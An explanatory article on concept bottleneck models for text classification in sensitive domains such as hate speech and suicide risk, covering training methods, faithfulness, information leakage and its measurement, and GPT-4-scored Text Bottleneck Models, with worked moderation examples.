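# Concept bottleneck explanations for language models that classify sensitive text

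## What a concept bottleneck is, and what it would take for one to be faithful

A concept bottleneck model classifies an input in two steps. It scores the input on a fixed list of concepts, which are properties a person can name and check, and then predicts a label from those scores alone. For a social media comment, the concepts might be "names a protected group", "insult" and "calls for violence", and the label "hateful" or "not hateful". A reviewer can look at the scores to see why the model flagged the comment, and can change a score they disagree with to see whether the flag remains.

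Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design and gave it its standard form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They trace the idea to 2009 systems for recognising faces and identifying animals, which ordinary neural networks soon beat on accuracy. They set out to show that a modern network with a concept layer could be about as accurate as one without it, using knee x-rays graded for arthritis and photographs of birds sorted by species. Others have since applied the design to text. For instance, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, train a layer of named concepts inside a language model.

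Many of the proposals for text concern sensitive material, including online comments that may be hateful or toxic, posts whose writers may be depressed or at risk of suicide, and clinical notes from which a hospital may want diagnosis codes or an estimate of risk. A bottleneck is only one of several kinds of explanation that researchers are pursuing in these fields. *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (2025) has language models identify depressive cues in a post and explain their reasoning in prose, and *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* (2026) is about explainable assessment of suicide risk.

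### From text to scores to label

Koh and colleagues write the model as f(g(x)), where x is the input text. The concept predictor g turns the text into a list of scores, ĉ = g(x), one for each concept. The label predictor f turns those scores into the prediction, ŷ = f(ĉ). Developers need examples with both a label y and concept annotations c to train the model, but only the text to use it. The concept predictor can be a large neural network that nobody can read. The label predictor is usually small enough to check by hand, often a weighted sum or a short decision tree.

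Suppose a comment scores 0.9 on "names a protected group", 0.7 on "insult" and 0.1 on "calls for violence". The label predictor multiplies these by weights of 1, 2 and 4 and adds a bias of −2.5:

0.9 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 − 2.5 = 0.2

This sum is the logit. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−0.2), turns it into a probability of about 0.55 that the comment is hateful. If the site flags everything above 0.5, it flags this comment. "Insult" contributed 1.4, more than either of the other concepts, although it has neither the highest score nor the largest weight. The contributions add up to the logit with no remainder, so the explanation is exact for this last step.

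A moderator reads the comment and decides that it contains no insult, perhaps because members of a group are using a rude word about themselves. She sets the insult score to 0, a change called an intervention. The logit falls to −1.2, the probability falls to about 0.23, and the model no longer flags the comment. By the same arithmetic, any insult score below 0.6 would have cleared the comment if the other two scores had stayed the same.

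She has learned how the label predictor responds to a different score. Koh and colleagues say explicitly that an intervention changes a value inside the model and does not change anything in the world. In their example, swelling in a knee may accompany arthritis without causing it, but correcting a wrong swelling score can still make the predicted arthritis grade more accurate. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) distinguishes correcting the predicted concept from editing the input so that the concept itself changes. In moderation, editing the input would mean rewriting the comment without the rude word and resubmitting it. All three scores might then change, and the new probability need not be 0.23.

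Interventions can make a model's predictions considerably more accurate. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of a model's ten predicted x-ray concepts with the values radiologists had recorded, its typical error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a grade that runs from 0 to 3. But another of their models, trained with little weight on predicting the concepts correctly, did slightly worse when given the true values, even though a user could inspect and edit its concept layer in the same way.

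### Three ways to train it, and two kinds of score

Those models differ in how they are trained, and Koh and colleagues give three training methods. L denotes a loss, a number that grows with the gap between a prediction and the truth.

Independent training fits the two parts separately. The concept predictor g minimises L(g(x), c), the gap between its scores and the annotations, while the label predictor f minimises L(f(c), y), using the annotators' concept values as input. The label predictor receives g's scores only when the model is in use. In the moderation example, f would learn its weights from comments on which people had either ticked "insult" or left it blank, but would then receive scores such as 0.7 from g.

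Sequential training fits g in the same way and then fits f on g's scores, minimising L(f(g(x)), y). If g gives high insult scores too often, training can shrink the weight on "insult" to compensate.

Joint training fits f and g together by minimising L(f(g(x)), y) + λL(g(x), c), with the concept losses summed over all the concepts. λ sets how heavily the loss penalises departures from the annotations. As λ goes to zero, the model becomes an ordinary black box whose middle layer has names attached, while a very large λ brings it close to the sequential version.

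The jointly trained model misidentified the species in 19.9% of the bird photographs, the independently trained model in 24.0% and the sequentially trained model in 24.3%, compared with 17.5% for a standard network. On the x-rays, the bottleneck models matched the standard network or did slightly better. The ranking changed when true concept values replaced the predicted ones. With all ten concepts replaced on the x-rays, the independently trained model had the lowest error, which makes sense because its label predictor had been trained on true values.

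*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) says that joint training gives the best labels, independent training gives the best concepts but somewhat worse labels, and sequential training combines the drawbacks. The 2020 figures do not fully match this summary. The joint bird model also had the lowest concept error (3.1% against 3.4%), and independent and sequential training use the same concept predictor, so their concept accuracy cannot differ.

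*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes soft concept labels, which are the raw probabilities, from hard ones, which a threshold has turned into yes or no. With a threshold of 0.5, the scores for the comment above become yes, yes, no, and its logit rises to 0.5. A second comment that differed only in scoring 0.55 on "insult" would get the same hard scores and also be flagged. With soft scores, its logit would be −0.1 and it would stay up.

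Hard scores discard degree, which sometimes matters. Lockhart and colleagues built an artificial data set in which uncertainty about the concept predicted the label. A model with hard scores got 51.9% right, about the same as guessing. They then ran the concept network repeatedly with random units switched off and averaged its yes-or-no answers, which recovers a measure of uncertainty, and accuracy rose to 95.2%. The usual objection to plain soft scores is leakage, meaning that the extra decimals can carry information about the label that isn't part of the concept's meaning.

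Soft scores also come on two scales, and a user who confuses them can make serious mistakes. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) counts both probabilities and logits as soft encoding. In their sequential and joint classifiers, Koh and colleagues fed the label predictor logits. On that scale, a probability of 0.7 becomes about 0.85, and 0 means a probability of 0.5. A moderator who entered 0 to mean "no insult" would therefore be telling such a system that an insult was as likely as not. Koh and colleagues avoided this problem by setting a corrected concept to a value near the bottom or top of the range seen in training. Corrections worked better when they fed the label predictor probabilities instead, but the error on birds without any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

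### Why a wrong explanation does harm

An explanation can affect whether a moderator acts on a label by taking down a post, or a clinician by calling a patient. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) measured how much explanations can sway readers. They had GPT-3, now a very old model, write reasons why each of 100 tweets was hateful and reasons why it was not. Across three rounds, 2,400 respondents rated the tweets with and without these texts. The explanations led readers to misjudge roughly a fifth of the tweets. For tweets that the data set labelled as not hateful, readers found the case for "hateful" somewhat more persuasive than the case against it (3.37 against 3.03 on a five-point scale, when the prompt simply asked why). The researchers had told GPT-3 which side to argue, so none of these texts reported a decision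 that it had reached.

Professional training does not obviously protect people from being misled by explanations. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for invented cases of depression. Without a recommendation, the clinicians scored 0.357, where 1 would mean always choosing what a panel of experts thought best. With a wrong recommendation and an explanation that listed four relevant features of the patient's history, they scored 0.262. This was the only form of explanation with which scores fell below the baseline by a statistically significant amount. The recommendations were simulated and the task was choosing a drug, so the result does not carry over directly to classifying text, but a concept bottleneck shows its users much the same kind of short list of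 named features.

Failing to flag text that needs attention also does damage. *BiasX* (2023), a study of explanations for content moderators, describes a case where the model explained an implicitly toxic statement as harmless and misled the people judging it. In suicide-risk assessment, the same mistake could mean that nobody follows up with a person at risk.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

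The explanations in Wang and colleagues' survey read well, but they may not be true of the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses the standard terms plausibility, for how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, for how accurately it reflects the process that produced the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, believes the accompanying explanation and gives it legal weight.

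They therefore argue that nobody should measure faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right. Such ratings measure plausibility, since a person who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and not need an explanation. They also argue that better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful. In their example, a system highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model decided. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) accordingly treats utility, whether an explanation helps someone reach a goal, as a third quality alongside faithfulness and plausibility.

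Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" should be verified by the same standards as any other. Recent work makes the same point about concept layers. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) treats concept explanations as claims to audit, and *AnyBottle* (2026) warns that a plausible explanation can build unwarranted trust whether or not it is accurate.

A bottleneck still differs from its main rivals, post-hoc methods, which explain a classifier after it has been trained. They might highlight influential words or train a small probe to read concepts off the network's internal activations. Koh and colleagues trained such probes on their standard bird network, and the probes got 9.3% of the concepts wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models. Even a good probe would have left a harder problem, because finding a pattern of activity that goes with "insult"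 does not show how to change that pattern alone, or whether the label depended on it.

A model's own written reasons are another kind of explanation. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) finds that they are convincing but that their faithfulness is unclear. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that existing tests of faithfulness check only whether a model's outputs agree with one another.

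In a strict bottleneck, the score of 0.7 enters the sum that gives the logit, so removing it always lowers the logit by 1.4. This is still true when the score comes from a language model prompted with "does this comment contain an insult?", but all the doubts about language models' self-reports then apply one step earlier, to the score.

### Three tests

A faithful concept explanation therefore needs more than an exact last step. Three questions cover what it needs.

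For a concept bottleneck to be faithful, each score must track its named concept. To test the "insult" score, one would collect comments, have people mark those that contain insults, and check whether the score is high on those and low on the rest. Koh and colleagues call the result concept accuracy and treat it as the precondition for meaningful interventions. If the insult score actually measures swearing, the moderator's explanation is wrong regardless of how the classifier combines the scores.

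For the explanation to be faithful, the label must depend on the text only through the concept scores. Suppose the developers find three concepts too few and let the label predictor see the raw text as well, and this bypass adds 1.5 to the logit of our comment. The probability of "hateful" is now about 0.85. When the moderator sets "insult" to 0, the probability falls only to about 0.57, and the comment stays flagged for reasons her screen doesn't show. Koh and colleagues discuss such a bypass as a remedy for an incomplete list of concepts, but concede that it undermines interventions, because the bypass may be responding to the same concept that the user has just changed. In the extreme case, the concept scores and the label are separate outputs of one network, and editing a score doesn't change the label at all.

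The model may not reach the scores for the reasons their names suggest. The 0.7 might come from an abusive phrase aimed at someone, but it might also come from features of a dialect, or from the name of a group if comments that mention that group were mostly insulting in the training data. In each case the label predictor multiplies 0.7 by 2 and gets 1.4, so this last step, though exact, can't show where the 0.7 came from.

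A system can pass any one of these tests and fail another, as four imaginary moderation systems show.

| System | Scores track the concepts | Label depends only on the scores | Scores arise for the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound concept scores, with a second route from the raw text to the label | Yes | No | Yes |
| Strict bottleneck whose "insult" score measures swearing | No | Yes | No |
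| Strict bottleneck whose "insult" score responds to group names, on data where the two nearly always occur together | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strict bottleneck that responds to insulting phrases but misses most veiled insults | Poorly | Yes | Yes, where it responds |

The group-name system is the troubling one because it would pass ordinary evaluation. Koh and colleagues note that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still show high concept accuracy on a skewed validation set. Moreau and colleagues require a faithful bottleneck to detect its concepts properly and each score to encode only its intended meaning. Yet on data where group names and insults always coincided, a model that responded to the group's name would get every insult score right, and their measure of leakage, which compares the information in predicted and true concepts, would be zero.

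Something similar does happen with images. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) examined the bird models using saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of an image influences an output. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the map for "leg color" missed the leg. The researchers add that saliency methods may be poorly suited to this task. Another explanation is specific to the bird training data, which gave every photograph of a species the same concept values, so a model could identify the species and infer its wing pattern from that. For this reason, *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) disputes the conclusion that bottlenecks are incapable of using the right evidence, and calls for tests on data whose concept labels describe the individual image.

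Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same bird data with other methods in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. The shared species labels match annotators' records for individual photographs only about 82% of the time, so a model that scores far above that must be predicting features the photograph does not show. They also built models in which each score could depend only on one small patch of the image. Under the species labels, these models' scores for body, wing and tail relied on the bird's head. This is firmer evidence than a saliency map, and it supports both sides of the earlier dispute because the models do use the wrong evidence, and the way people label concepts contributes a lot to the problem. A moderation data set that marked "insult" on every comment already labelled hateful would encourage the same shortcut, but only tests on text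 can show whether a given text model takes it.

The reasons behind a score also affect what happens when someone corrects it. Saralajew and colleagues did not test interventions, but they explain why wrong reasons should undermine them. The label predictor learns its weights from the scores it receives in training. If the "insult" score has in practice been tracking mentions of a group, then the weight of 2 is a weight on mentions of that group. A moderator who finds no insult and enters 0 is right about the comment, but the label predictor responds as if the comment did not mention the group.

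## How concept scores can carry the answer without the concept

Two comments might each contain an insult, one hateful because it insults somebody for belonging to a protected group, and the other an ordinary rude reply. The concept predictor gives "insult" a score of 0.71 for the hateful comment and 0.69 for the rude one. Both scores are on the correct side of 0.5, so a check of concept accuracy would count both as right. But the label predictor may have learned the logit 200(c − 0.70), where c is the insult score. The hateful comment then gets a logit of 2 and a probability of about 0.88, and the rude one gets −2 and about 0.12. The site takes down the hateful comment and leaves the rude one up, although the moderator sees the same explanation, "insult", for both.

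This is leakage. The label depends on the text only through the concept score, as it should in a bottleneck, but the score also contains information about the label that isn't part of the meaning of "insult". Corrections therefore go wrong. When a moderator enters 1 to confirm that the rude comment contains an insult, its logit rises to 60, and the predicted probability that the comment is hateful becomes almost 1.

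Leakage can occur without a weight as large as 200, which would look odd to anyone who inspected the label predictor. If twenty concepts each score 0.01 above their midpoint on hateful comments and 0.01 below it on the rest, weights of 10 produce the same logits of 2 and −2. The scores for both groups would look identical if displayed to one decimal place.

Joint training directly rewards the concept predictor for such differences, because they reduce the label loss. They also arise when the concept predictor is trained without labels. Lockhart and colleagues explain why with points on a plane that fall into four clusters. There is one concept and one label, and knowing whether the concept is present doesn't help to predict the label. The concept is present in the two upper clusters and absent from the two lower ones. A network that learns the concept draws a line between the two pairs and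 turns each point's distance from the line into a score. With a weight of 1 on that distance, the cluster centres would score about 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88, and their labels are no, yes, no and yes, in that order. The score therefore reveals the label as well as the concept. A label predictor that compared each point with its three nearest neighbours was right 85.6% of the time with these soft scores and 49.5% with rounded ones.

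In text, the distance from the line between insult and non-insult might reflect how harsh an insult is. This is leakage if the developers defined "insult" as present or absent, because harshness is then extra information. If they defined it as a scale of severity and had people annotate it that way, harshness is part of the concept.

### The experiments that established leakage

According to Lockhart and colleagues, Margeloiu and colleagues first showed leakage in jointly trained models in 2021. Their saliency maps of bird models also cast doubt on where concept scores come from. Later that year, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, by Mahinpei and colleagues, gave the best-known demonstration of leakage, using sequential training.

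Lockhart and colleagues describe an experiment in which Mahinpei and colleagues trained a model to say whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using only two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4". They removed every 3 and 4 from the training and test images, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". A model that used the concepts as named could only guess, but theirs was right about 69% of the time.

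Lockhart and colleagues repeated the experiment and got 67.3% with soft scores and 50.5% with hard ones. They also ran a version that kept the 3s and 4s. If all ten digits are equally common, the two concepts determine the answer for a fifth of the images, and guessing on the rest gives an expected accuracy of 60%. The model with hard scores got 59.6%, which shows how closely hard scores can follow the named concepts. With soft scores it got 64.2%, more than the concepts can account for.

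*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) proposes a model that predicts the concepts one after another and has a side channel for information that the concepts miss. Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) cites the paper for the argument that leakage makes interventions unpredictable, since changing a score may also change the hidden information in it.

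In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) tested how far leakage can go by using concepts with no meaning. They took a trained image network, multiplied its internal activations by random numbers, and gave the results to a label predictor as if they were concept scores. On a standard set of photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random scores and approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Bottlenecks with real concept names were only marginally more accurate than random ones of the same size.

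Suppose the network has two useful internal features, a and b, and the two "concept" scores are a + b and a − b. A label predictor can recover a by adding the scores and halving the result. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove more generally that if the activations vary in only m directions, m random scores are almost certain to be enough to recover the activations exactly. High label accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model is using its concepts as named.

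Most of this work used images or synthetic tabular data. The mechanism doesn't depend on images, and a text model also computes its concept scores from internal activations, but these results don't show how much a given hate-speech or clinical model leaks.

### Rounding, voting and training on true values

Rounding the scores to yes or no removes the extra information in the opening example, because both comments become "yes" on "insult" and the label predictor has to treat them alike. But k yes-or-no scores can form 2^k patterns, over a million for 20 concepts, and some of those patterns can encode the label.

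Suppose a concept predictor scores ten minor concepts, such as "asks a question" and "mentions a place", each present in half of hateful comments and half of other comments. The predictor gets each concept right 90% of the time, but all its mistakes on hateful comments are a false "yes" and all its mistakes on other comments are a false "no". Hateful comments then average six yeses and the others four. If the scores vary independently and half of the comments are hateful, counting yeses (and guessing when there are exactly five) identifies the label about 73% of the time. Counting the concepts that are actually present would identify it 50% of the time. With a hundred such concepts, counting the predictor's yeses would identify the label about 98% of the time, although each score would still be 90% accurate.

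Researchers disagree about whether rounding concept scores prevents leakage. Lockhart and colleagues write that it does so completely, but Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, cite Mahinpei and colleagues' finding that rounded, or "hard", scores still leak, though less. On data that Lockhart and colleagues used to expose leakage, hard scores predicted the answer no better than chance. But those data sets had only one or two easy concepts, so the concept predictor made few mistakes that could have formed a pattern revealing the answer. A moderation model with dozens of vague concepts leaves more room for such patterns.

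Rounding also discards the model's uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues restore it by averaging over repeated runs, but the rounding has to come before the averaging. On the four clusters, averaging the rounded answers gave 49.7% accuracy, which is chance, while averaging the soft scores gave 83.7% because the leakage was still there.

Independent training is another remedy, because a label predictor trained only on the annotators' 0s and 1s can't learn to separate 0.71 from 0.69. With a weight of 2 on "insult", that difference would shift the logit by 0.04. The extra information stays in the score, but the label predictor has not learned to use it. Other researchers have tried penalizing leakage during training, including for text. None of these remedies helps if the developers use the label to construct the concept targets, since an accurate concept predictor will then reproduce the label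 information those targets contain.

### Two measures from 2025

Makonnen and colleagues define leakage as the information that the predicted concepts ĉ give about the label y once the true concepts c are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the label. If half of all comments with insults are hateful, knowing that a comment contains an insult leaves one bit of uncertainty about its label. A classifier that also sees the predicted score, and gives the correct label a probability of 0.88, leaves about 0.18 bits. The estimated leakage is the difference, 0.82 bits. If the scores perfectly separated hateful comments from the rest, a steeper classifier would bring the estimate closer to one bit, so the estimate depends on how well the classifiers are trained.

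Makonnen and colleagues trained two models, one on the true concepts and one on the true and predicted concepts together. They tested the method on artificial data in which they could set the amount of leakage. Some features of each example determined the concepts, and others affected both the concept scores and the label. The leakage estimates fell as the built-in leakage fell in nearly all of their set-ups, most reliably with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. They attribute these to noise and the limits of the implementation. Estimates were generally higher with 50 concepts than with 200, so a longer list does not necessarily mean more leakage.

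In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compare predicted and true concepts directly. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. Then they train one linear classifier on the true value of the weakest concept and another on its predicted value, and record the gap in F1, a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses. They repeat this with the two weakest concepts, the three weakest, and so on through the whole list. Earlier tests had looked only at concepts known to be irrelevant to the label, where any success at predicting it is suspicious.

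Suppose three concepts are added one at a time, in the order "asks a question", "names a protected group" and "insult". The true values give F1 scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 after each addition, and the predicted values give 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75. The gaps are 0.4, 0.2 and −0.05. Debole and colleagues count negative gaps as zero, so the average gap is 0.2. They divide this by the room for improvement, which is 1 minus the average F1 of the true values, or 0.5. The leakage score is therefore 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

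The two measures can disagree about the same model. Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes inter-concept leakage, where the score for one concept contains extra information about another concept on the list, from task leakage, where the extra information is about the label. Suppose the "asks a question" score also reveals whether the comment names a protected group. Debole and colleagues' measure detects this because the weakest concept's score predicts the label better than its true value could. Makonnen and colleagues' measure is zero if the score reveals nothing else, because it holds the true value of "names a protected group" fixed. A moderator should care about both kinds of leakage, since setting "names a protected group" to 0 would not remove its influence if a second score repeated the same information.

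Both measures require true concept annotations. They detect information that a newly trained classifier can find in the scores, whether or not the deployed label predictor uses it.

### Concepts labelled by foundation models

Annotating thousands of examples for dozens of concepts is expensive, so developers increasingly have a large pretrained model do it. Debole and colleagues compared bottlenecks trained on such labels with one trained on reference annotations, using the same concept list for all of them. The tasks were to detect a red pill-shaped object in computer-generated scenes, to predict the recorded gender of celebrities from 39 facial attributes, and to identify bird species. These are the leakage scores:

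| Source of the concept labels | Generated scenes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference annotations | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Yes-or-no answers from LLaVA-Phi3, a model that answers questions about images | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Image–text similarity from CLIP (LaBo method) | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Image–text similarity from CLIP (label-free method) | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Detections from Grounding DINO, an object detector | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

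Models trained on machine labels often had more leakage on the scenes and the faces, but less on the birds. Low leakage can also mean that the concept scores contain little useful information of any kind. This was the case on the generated scenes for the models trained on LLaVA-Phi3 and Grounding DINO labels, which had F1 scores of only 0.54 and 0.52 for the final label. The label-free method reached 0.96 on the same task, but that score alone would not have revealed that its concept accuracy was only 0.31, compared with 0.99 for the model with reference annotations.

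Debole and colleagues acknowledge that larger models might annotate better, and the labelling models they tested are now old. But better annotation wouldn't fully solve the problem, since the model trained on reference annotations still scored 0.41 on faces, with "big lips" and "bald" apparently contributing the most. Even with all 39 concepts, the predicted values did better than the true ones for every model, so the scores contained information from outside the list.

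### Wrong scores without leakage

A model can have no leakage and still give false explanations. Suppose developers train a "threat" detector on emails and then use it on the chat of an online game, where players routinely tell each other "I'm going to destroy you". The detector wrongly marks such phrases as threats, equally often in hateful and harmless comments. There is no leakage because the errors are unrelated to the label, but the score no longer tracks threats.

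Schmalwasser and colleagues studied this problem in post-hoc concept bottlenecks, which learn to predict concepts from the activations of an existing, fixed network, often using a separate data set. Each test image showed one object with a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square, and the label was the combination of all three. They learned the concepts either from images like these or from abstract patterns that showed the same colours and textures in other forms. Concepts learned from the patterns were 98% accurate on more patterns but 77% on the test images.

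The label predictor, trained on the faulty scores, still identified every object correctly, so its accuracy didn't reveal the errors in the scores. The researchers then replaced it with the correct rule, which assigns "red, striped, square" to the class of red striped squares. With the same scores, this rule was right 21% of the time. The trained predictor had learned to identify objects from scores that described the image incorrectly.

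Schmalwasser and colleagues conclude that unfaithfulness and leakage can each occur without the other. They call a concept predictor faithful if its scores match the true concepts on the data where people use the model. This is the requirement that scores track their named concepts, and it doesn't cover whether the model reaches the scores for the right reasons. Their measurements support only the claim that leakage can occur without unfaithfulness. When they learned the concepts from the task's own images, every concept score was correct, but the trained label predictor still exploited leaked information. Their result of zero leakage came from replacing the trained label predictor with the correct rule, which makes leakage zero by the definition of the score they used. The game chat shows that unfaithfulness can occur without leakage, so that claim doesn't depend on the experiment.

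They also offer a check that requires no concept annotations for the new data. They train a simple classifier on the network's activations to tell the concept training data from the task data. If its error rate is ε, the estimated distance between the two sets is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 for a classifier that can only guess and 1.8 for one with 5% errors. Across their sets of images, the correlation between this distance and the loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9. Developers could use the same check to test whether their emails resemble their game chat. The check assumes that the concept means the same thing in both sets, so it would not reveal that two communities disagree about what counts as an insult.

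Errors in machine-made labels can have the same effect. When Schmalwasser and colleagues randomly flipped 25% of the correct concept labels, the concept predictor still reached 98% accuracy, because random mistakes average out in training. With labels from CLIP it reached 56%, because CLIP's mistakes were systematically tied to particular features of the images. A language model that marked "insult" whenever a text used a certain dialect would make the same kind of mistake, and collecting more examples would not cancel it out.

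Concept accuracy can also be misleadingly high when most concepts are absent from most examples. With labels from Grounding DINO, the concept scores were 85% accurate, but applying the correct rule to them classified only 4% of the objects correctly, close to the 1 in 36 expected from guessing. The detector had trouble recognising concepts that were present. It was trained on natural photographs, so simple shapes on a white background may have been unusually hard for it. But threats and slurs are also rare in most collections of comments, and a "threat" score that was almost always negative would look accurate there.

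### The defence of leakage

Most researchers treat leakage as a defect to remove, but Espinosa Zarlenga argues that useful models often need some of it. His premise is that real concept lists are incomplete, so the input contains information about the label that even the true concepts lack. This is hard to dispute for hate speech, where a list with "insult" and "names a protected group" can't distinguish an attack from a post that quotes the attack to complain about it.

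An incomplete list of concepts limits accuracy. If 70% of the comments with the same pattern of concepts are hateful, a rule that uses only the pattern can classify at most 70% of them correctly. Espinosa Zarlenga measured this effect on bird photographs by keeping 22 of the original 112 concepts. An independently trained bottleneck, which leaks very little, identified the species in 47.6% of the photographs. A model that had 500 unnamed activations in addition to its 22 concept scores identified 73.3%.

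He also judges that a large loss of accuracy is highly undesirable, even if it makes a model more interpretable. If that is right, and the list of concepts must stay incomplete, information about the label has to get through in some other form. He argues that developers cannot complete the list because nobody can foresee every concept, and that models with automatically generated lists still tend to perform worse than ordinary networks.

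The last premise is that the extra information need not spoil interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localisation. For sufficiency, the model's representation of each concept must divide into a part that an intervention changes and a residual, and the residuals together must hold the information about the label that is in the input but not in the concepts. For localisation, the part that an intervention changes must matter to the label about as much as the true concept does. To encourage both, he adds a term to the training loss that penalises label errors made when every concept has its true value.

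He proves that minimising this term achieves sufficiency, provided that interventions change only the concept part and the label predictor is flexible enough. He hypothesises that it also produces localisation, because neural networks tend to learn the simpler of two solutions. His experiments support this hypothesis. Once he added the term, corrections improved several leaky models that had hardly benefited from them before. This is good evidence against the claim that leakage always ruins interventions. But it does not apply to a model like the one in the opening example, where entering a new score overwrites the decimals that held the extra information, because Espinosa Zarlenga requires interventions to leave that information intact.

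His evidence on interpretability is less convincing. For each bird species, he compared the five largest weights in the model with 500 extra, unnamed activations to the five largest in the independent bottleneck. An average of 4.31 of the five matched, close to the 4.45 for two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starting points. But many small weights can outweigh a few large ones. If all activations lie between 0 and 1, five concepts with weights of 1 can add at most 5 to a logit, while 500 extra activations with weights of 0.05 can add up to 25. The gain in accuracy from 47.6% to 73.3% suggests that the extra activations determine the prediction in many cases.

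He also argues that partial explanations are useful, and that a bottleneck without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either if its concept list is incomplete. This conflates explaining why a comment is hateful with explaining how the model reached its prediction. An incomplete list can't fully explain why a comment is hateful, but a bottleneck without leakage can still show exactly how its scores led to its prediction, even when that prediction is wrong. In a model with leakage, the named concepts don't fully account for the prediction, so the explanation is less faithful regardless of accuracy.

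The difference matters most when the explanation justifies a decision. If a site tells a user that it removed a comment because it contained an insult, the user can dispute that, but they can't dispute 500 unnamed activations, which might reflect the comment's dialect. Espinosa Zarlenga calls it a legitimate concern that leakage may make such shortcuts easier for models to learn, but he sets it aside as a general problem of neural networks, which still leaves a moderation team with the problem in its own model.

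His defence is strong where the concepts serve as controls or hints. For example, a leaky model's higher accuracy would be useful for sorting comments into a queue for human reviewers, who read each one and give their own reasons. The defence can also hold for an automatic decision if the named concepts are enough to support that decision by themselves. Developers could check this by training a second label predictor on the annotators' yes-or-no values and running it on rounded concept scores. They would then offer the concepts as the reason only when this predictor reaches the same decision as the leaky model.

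A drawback of such a check is that the two models would sometimes disagree. The gap in accuracy between the two bird models means they must disagree on at least a quarter of the photographs, though disagreement might be rarer with two labels than with 200 species. For the two comments at the start, rounding makes both insult scores "yes", so the second predictor has to treat them alike. It must then disagree with the leaky model about one of them, and for that comment "insult" can't be the site's reason.

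## Text Bottleneck Models and the adjective model for hate speech

Developers can now score text for concepts without training a concept predictor on annotated examples. They write a question for each concept, ask a large language model to answer it about the text, and convert the answers into numbers. The label predictor can stay small, but the concept predictor becomes a general-purpose network with billions of parameters.

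### Concepts that GPT-4 proposes and scores

*Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early system of this kind, the Text Bottleneck Model. GPT-4 generates and scores its concepts. Each concept has a description, a question, a set of allowed answers, a guide to choosing between them and a number for each answer. One sample concept in the paper's prompt, for rating toxicity, is "explicit language". Its question is about the nature of the language in the text, and the answers "explicit", "strong", "non-explicit" and "uncertain" count as 2, 1, −1 and 0.

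The list of concepts starts empty and can grow over 30 rounds. In each round, the program looks for training texts with similar concept scores whose labels the model predicts badly. In Ludan and colleagues' example, two restaurant reviews both praise the food and the atmosphere, but one gives three stars and the other five. The program shows GPT-4 a batch of such texts, their labels and the current concepts, and asks for a new concept that would separate the texts. GPT-4 might propose "menu variety", because the three-star review complains about the limited choice. A second prompt fixes faults such as overlapping answers or leading questions. The program then refits the label predictor with the new concept and keeps the concept only if predictions improve by more than a set amount on a sample of 100 training texts.

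To score a text, GPT-4 copies snippets that might support each answer, writes a short comparison of them and then chooses an answer. The snippets help a reader find the passage to check. They can influence the answer because GPT-4 writes them first, but the answer may not follow from them. The label predictor is a linear or logistic regression, so a user can see what each answer contributed to the prediction.

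Converting the answers to numbers also loses information. "Uncertain" and "not applicable" usually both count as 0, so the label predictor can't distinguish a text that GPT-4 couldn't judge from one to which the question didn't apply. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) criticises existing methods more generally for ignoring how uncertain a language model's concept annotations are, which makes errors from hallucination more likely.

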